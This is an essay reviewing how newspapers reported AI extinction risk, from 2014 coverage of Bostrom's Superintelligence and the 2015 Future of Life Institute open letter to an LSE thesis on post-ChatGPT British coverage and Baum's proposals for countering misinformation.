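Newspapers wrote about extinction from AI far more often after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Horváthová (2025), a master's student at the London School of Economics, studied how they covered it in *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*. She searched a newspaper database for British articles from the day of the release to 30 May 2023 and found 423, of which 196 from 33 newspapers were relevant. Most of these mentioned existential risk only in passing.

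She chose five for close reading: a long feature in the *Daily Mail*, a news report in *The Independent*, an opinion piece in *The Guardian*, an article by two Oxford professors in *The Times*, and a column in the Scottish *Herald*. She used critical discourse analysis, the study of how language reflects and reinforces power. She looked first at the wording of each article, then at who wrote it and whom it quoted, and finally at its social setting.

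Horváthová found alarmist language, a habit of giving machines human qualities, and a tendency to treat technical progress as unstoppable. The writers relied heavily on a few prominent figures such as Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Geoffrey Hinton. They usually quoted somebody on extinction and then turned to subjects such as jobs or competition with China, without explaining how extinction might happen. The *Daily Mail* feature included Bostrom's paperclip thought experiment, in which the machine isn't a weapon, and also announced that killer robots were no longer a "sci-fi dystopia". The *Guardian* writer called discussions of extinction silly and, like Lanier, compared the fear of AI to religious belief.

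Her evidence for a link with science fiction is weaker than her title suggests. She concedes that the articles didn't mention science fiction very often, and she bases the link mainly on the earlier scholarship in her background chapter. Five articles are also too few to show how common any of these habits were. Her definition of existential risk includes autonomous weapons, so it is broader than Bostrom's. She also twice credits him with founding the Future of Life Institute, but he founded the Future of Humanity Institute.

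Horváthová says that she is left-wing, that she opposes the focus on distant dangers from AI, and that she came to the topic because the press seemed apocalyptic to her. She doesn't object to science fiction itself, and hopes it can help people imagine fairer technology.

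## How the distortions arose and who tried to correct them

Newspapers were warning about killer robots before Bostrom's book came out. For *Reading risk in online news articles about artificial intelligence*, a master's project at the University of Alberta, Jones (2015) collected 340 articles from 2014 containing the words "artificial intelligence". They came from the websites of The New York Times, The Guardian, The Sydney Morning Herald and The Toronto Star, and 105 of them discussed the good or bad effects of AI at length. Jones found the headlines mostly combative. "Beware killer robots" ran in Sydney on 4 January, six months before the book's British publication. This is one reader's interpretation of four newspapers, but the dates show that the book didn't start the habit. By 30 August, a Guardian headline listed "killer viruses, rogue AI and the paperclip apocalypse", placing Bostrom's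 example among dangers that editors already knew how to present.

### From the book to the headline

Excerpts and interviews usually kept at least some of the conditions on Bostrom's claim about catastrophe, since they consisted largely of his own words. In the cases compared here, the conditions most often disappeared in the headline. Slate used the word "terrified" in its headline for an excerpt in which Bostrom argued patiently about goals, and Salon's headline referred to a robot apocalypse, although the interview did not discuss robots. One exception was HuffPost, which kept the word "could" in its headline but left out the condition in the article.

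Headlines leave out conditions partly because they are short. "You Should Be Terrified of Superintelligent Machines" has seven words. Adding "unless their makers have solved the control problem" would more than double its length, and most readers wouldn't know what the control problem is.

Conditions can also wear away when nobody is especially careless. Suppose that a claim has three conditions, that it goes through five retellings, and that each reteller keeps each condition nine times out of ten. The chance that all three survive is:

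0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.21

The numbers are invented, and real losses are less evenly spread. But a reteller can restore a lost condition only by returning to the book, and later retellers often had no reason to, because they were responding to the previous retelling.

### Musk's tweet and its rebuttals

In August 2014 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, recommended the book on Twitter. Khatchadourian quotes him as adding, "We need to be super careful with AI. Potentially more dangerous than nukes." The tweet is closer to Bostrom's view than its reputation suggests, because "potentially" is a hedge and Bostrom does think people need to be careful.

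Musk did not specify in his tweet what kind of AI he meant. Bostrom's warning is about superintelligence, but most people who read "AI" in 2014 would have thought of software they already had, such as speech recognition and film recommendations. The omission made the tweet easy to answer, because anyone could point out that existing software was feeble.

Brundage had answers like this in mind when he complained of "mischaracterizations" in the media, citing two opinion pieces. The first was Gigaom's "When data becomes dangerous: Why Elon Musk is right and wrong about AI". His reference list dates it to April 2014, before the book was out, but its web address contains the date 4 August, within days of the tweet. Business Insider published the second on 21 January 2015, with a title that referred to seven reasons why Musk was wrong to think that "Intelligent Robots Will One Day Kill Us All".

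Both titles mention Musk but not Bostrom. Business Insider's also changes Musk's tweet, replacing "potentially" with "will", AI with robots, and a danger with the death of everyone. Gigaom's is milder, since it describes Musk as partly right.

Brundage objects that such pieces often miss Bostrom's reason for starting safety research decades ahead. He is right about the book but a little hard on the columnists. Musk's tweet doesn't give that reason, so columnists responding to the tweet may not have misread the book. The problem arises when readers who know Bostrom only through the tweet conclude that he has been refuted.

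The weakness of current software is good evidence against a claim that dangerous machines are about to arrive. To use it against Bostrom's argument, a critic would also have to show that researchers could solve the control problem in the time remaining. Oren Etzioni, who did engage with the book's evidence, also did not show this in 2016.

### The open letter of January 2015

An open letter published five months after Musk's tweet is short enough to compare line by line with the headlines, which makes it a convenient test of how they work. Bostrom signed the letter, and the press treated it as part of the same story as *Superintelligence*, though it isn't a summary of the book.

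The Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run organisation concerned with threats to humanity's survival, had held a three-day conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico from 2 January, with about 70 researchers and no reporters. On 11 January it published the letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The signatories wrote that AI research was progressing steadily and could bring huge benefits, even the end of disease and poverty. They thought it important to study how to obtain those benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls", and recommended "expanded research" on making AI systems robust and beneficial. They also wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do."

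The letter's four paragraphs do not mention superintelligence, extinction or robots. Its signatories included Musk, Stephen Hawking and Eliezer Yudkowsky, but also Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory, and Etzioni, who is unlikely to have signed a prediction of doom.

A longer document accompanied the letter, and Russell, Dewey and Tegmark later published a version of it in a journal as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The document gave examples of useful research and included a section on superintelligence. The news agency AFP listed some of the concerns fairly: weapons that might kill indiscriminately, liability for driverless cars, and losing control of systems that no longer match human wishes. Its headline, *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015), is also a fair paraphrase.

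CNET's story, *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* (Statt, 2015), misrepresented the letter. Statt's first sentence says that a "sociopathic supercomputer" able to enslave mankind is decades away, but that experts are preparing for the time "when -- not if" machines become smarter than people. The letter doesn't mention a sociopathic computer or say that machines are certain to become smarter than people. Statt also wrote that it pledged to coordinate progress in the field so that AI didn't grow beyond human control, whereas the signatories had recommended a subject for research. He then quoted the letter accurately, so a patient reader could have noticed the difference.

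The same phrase appeared on the discussion site Slashdot, in hypnosec's *AI Experts Sign Open Letter Pledging To Protect Mankind From Machines*. Its summary presents "protecting mankind from machines" as something the letter itself urges. Hypnosec may have borrowed the phrase or arrived at it independently, but either way a headline writer's gloss had become part of the letter's reported contents.

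The BBC's error was mainly in its headline, *Experts pledge to rein in AI research*. Reining in research means restraining it, but the letter asked for more research. The article opens more mildly, reporting that scientists had pledged to ensure that AI research benefits mankind, and mostly doesn't contradict the letter.

The article does bring in frightening material from elsewhere. Under the subheading "Rampant AI", it repeats Hawking's remark from early December that AI could "spell the end of the human race". The quotation is genuine and the BBC dates it, but a hurried reader would attach it to the letter. ITPro's *Stephen Hawking signs open letter against AI "pitfalls"* similarly added Musk's remark at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) the previous October that AI was "probably" the biggest existential threat. It even put robots into the hopeful part, reporting that the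 letter looked forward to smart robots helping to stop the spread of diseases. Gizmodo's *How AI Could Ruin Humanity, According to Smart Humans* reduced the proposal to not building "mechanized Horsemen of the Apocalypse".

### Sofge's correction

The journalist Erik Sofge replied the same week in Popular Science with *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015). He singled out CNET and the BBC, calling the BBC's headline a falsehood, and pointed out that neither had quoted anyone who worked on the letter. Reporters had instead used old remarks by Musk and Hawking, neither of whom was an AI researcher.

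Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell who had contributed to the letter and its companion document, told Sofge that the popular press "goes for this really extreme angle of superintelligence, and AI taking over". He said the researchers wanted to show that this was one possible worry but "not that big of a worry for us". He was more concerned about systems that reach a high-level goal by a means nobody anticipated, a milder problem related to Bostrom's perverse instantiation. Viktoriya Krakovna, one of the institute's founders, was alarmed that the coverage had focused almost exclusively on superintelligence. She said the institute had wanted to present AI researchers as "a community of responsible people".

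Selman also doubted the intelligence explosion. He said that people new to the field underestimate how quickly problems grow, and that "unlimited resources don't mean an exponential scaling up." In many problems the number of combinations to check doubles with every variable added, so a computer a thousand times more powerful can handle only about ten more variables, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. This is a serious argument that recalcitrance might rise steeply, although a machine that settles for good approximate answers could avoid much of the extra computation. The argument is unrelated to whether the BBC misreported the letter. Sofge did not separate the two complaints, so his readers could easily mistake a disputed opinion about AI for a correction of fact.

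Sofge also overstated his case about the institute. He wrote that it hoped researchers would explore runaway AI "though not with any particular urgency", and he insisted that this was a question and not a threat. He wrote of the journalists, "They are lying to you." Musk then announced that he was giving $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, with the institute to administer the grants. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots dates the announcement to 15 January. Sofge added an update admitting that he had "underplayed" the institute's interest in immediate action on superintelligence, or perhaps underestimated how panicked Musk was.

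Sofge could have found this out earlier. On 14 January the University of Washington's *UW's Calo, Weld advocate research for 'robust, beneficial' artificial intelligence* (2015) described the institute as focusing on the potential risks of human-level AI. The University of Georgia's *Newsletter 2015* (2015) reports the same from the institute's website, and names Bostrom, Musk, Hawking and Stuart Russell as members of its advisory board. Russell co-wrote the standard AI textbook, so the worry wasn't confined to celebrities. Even the BBC article he attacked mentioned that the institute tries to head off risks that could wipe out humanity.

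As Sofge reported it, Krakovna complained that the letter covered many subjects and the press had picked one. Sofge turned this into a claim that the institute was barely concerned with that subject. The institute seems to have held no grudge, since its own notice about the letter, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015), lists Popular Science, the BBC and CNET as sample coverage.

Reassuring headlines also leave out qualifications. On 30 January, Popular Science published another article by Sofge, "Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better". Brundage quotes Yoshua Bengio's remarks about complexity from that article. Bengio also says there, "We just don't know enough to be able to make anything but informed guesses", which isn't a claim to know better.

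### Doom or a reprieve

Khatchadourian observed later in 2015 that both sides of the debate had "appeared in caricature", with headlines about either doom or a reprieve from it. He blamed this on the argument having taken place on blogs and in the popular press, outside peer-reviewed journals. The subtitle of his own article was a question about whether AI would bring "utopia or destruction".

Bostrom is partly responsible for this choice of extremes. Khatchadourian reports that Bostrom expects humanity eventually either to become something far greater or to perish, and thinks a future much like the present increasingly unlikely. But he was describing the very long run, while the headlines were about what a new technology would do.

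Headlines that announce doom and headlines that announce a false alarm both leave out the part of the book in which Bostrom asks people to act. At a Royal Society meeting in 2015, an AI researcher told him that nobody would be able to contain an advanced AI. Bostrom answered that he was frustrated because people tended to think either that the problem was hopeless or that it would solve itself, and both views implied "that we don't have to make any effort now".

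Bostrom also worried about the calmer discussion that researchers such as Selman preferred. When Khatchadourian asked him about the growing interest in privacy, unemployment and driverless cars, he said, "My fear is that it would swallow up the concerns for the longer term". He conceded that building bridges to people working on those subjects might be useful.

Both parts of that answer seem reasonable. The letter's mild wording let cautious scientists sign alongside Bostrom, which a letter about extinction might not have done. But when Selman called superintelligence a small worry, he was judging how serious the danger was, not correcting the press. In July 2023, Fortune reported that two of the three "godfathers" of AI thought the technology could cause humanity's downfall, whereas Popular Science had told readers in 2015 that AI researchers knew better.

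The noisy coverage also had some benefits. Khatchadourian writes that researchers applied for Musk's money instead of mocking him, and Brundage notes that $1.5 million of it was to go to a centre led by Bostrom. Musk might have given the money without the headlines, though, so these benefits don't excuse them.

### Baum's proposals

The most systematic attempt at a remedy is Seth Baum's *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (*Information*, 2018). Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, attributes the amount of misinformation to science fiction, the media's habit of circulating celebrities' casual comments, and the low profile of careful scholarship. He thinks preventing a false belief is usually better than correcting it, because of how memory works.

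In the experiments he cites, psychologists told people a story about a fire caused by volatile chemicals, then told them that there had been no such chemicals. When asked, the subjects agreed that the chemicals had been absent, but they still gave them as the cause of the fire. An old belief fades only gradually after people accept a new one that contradicts it. Someone might therefore agree that Bostrom's machine isn't evil and still picture an evil machine when explaining why it would be dangerous.

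Baum suggests several ways to stop errors from spreading:

- Teach the people whom journalists quote. American weather presenters took courses on climate science so that they could pass it on to viewers, and AI researchers who don't study general intelligence are in a similar position.
- Make errors costly. In one experiment, state legislators who received letters warning them about fact-checkers made fewer false statements.
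- Offer journalists real disagreements to report, such as how far governments should regulate AI, so that they can cover two sides without inventing one.
- Press AI companies, through their customers and employees, to describe superintelligence accurately.

He has less hope for the law. The American government's case against the tobacco companies for deceiving the public began in 1999, and the courts didn't finally uphold the ruling until 2009.

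Baum recommends correcting errors that have already spread by explaining what is wrong, what is right and why. A review of studies in science teaching found this the most effective method, though it needs an attentive reader. He advises against only saying that a claim is false, because repeating the claim can strengthen it in memory. Psychologists have since had trouble reproducing that effect, so this advice is less well supported than it seemed in 2018. He also recommends warning people about a false claim before they hear it, and reassuring them of their worth, which the idea of a smarter machine may threaten. He thinks Terminator pictures may do harm by encouraging people to dismiss the subject as fiction.

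One of Baum's suggestions would probably make matters worse. He considers Steven Pinker badly misinformed about AI and proposes spreading the message that "Steven Pinker is unenlightened about AI", a play on the title of Pinker's book *Enlightenment Now*. Pinker is a good example, because he had written that as far as he knew nobody was trying to build artificial general intelligence, and a survey by Baum had found 45 such projects. But the slogan would be as crude as the headlines it was meant to counter. Baum does warn that public criticism can damage relationships and that professional contrarians may enjoy it.

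He also defines misinformation very broadly, to include any claim that turns out to be false. By that definition *Superintelligence* probably contains misinformation, since Bostrom himself writes that many of its points are probably wrong. Whether a journalist has reported Bostrom accurately is a separate question, and much easier to settle.

### Whether correction worked

Baum's evidence comes from research on climate change, health policy and science teaching. He didn't test his proposals on beliefs about superintelligence, and he calls his ideas about prevention more speculative than those about correction. The Future of Life Institute tried something close to his preferred method on a page of common myths about advanced AI. The page sets each myth beside the worry that researchers actually have, so a reader can replace the idea of an evil or conscious machine with that of a competent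 one with the wrong goals. This is better than only denying the myths, but there seems to be no study of whether the page changed anybody's mind.

The old phrases survived. The Fortune story of July 2023 was about experts who played down the "nightmare scenario" of "evil robot overlords", a scenario Bostrom had rejected nine years earlier. The same experts wanted strong regulation and international collaboration. Such examples don't prove that the corrections failed, since nobody knows how common the phrases would have been without them.

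Some of the old errors have become less wrong because the people they misdescribed have changed their position. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done "safely and controllably". "Experts pledge to rein in AI research" would be an acceptable headline for that statement. Fortune (2025) quotes one signatory, the actor Stephen Fry, as saying that superintelligence would "by definition" be a power people could "neither understand nor control". But Bostrom defines superintelligence only by how well it performs, and the statement Fry signed allows that it might be controllable.
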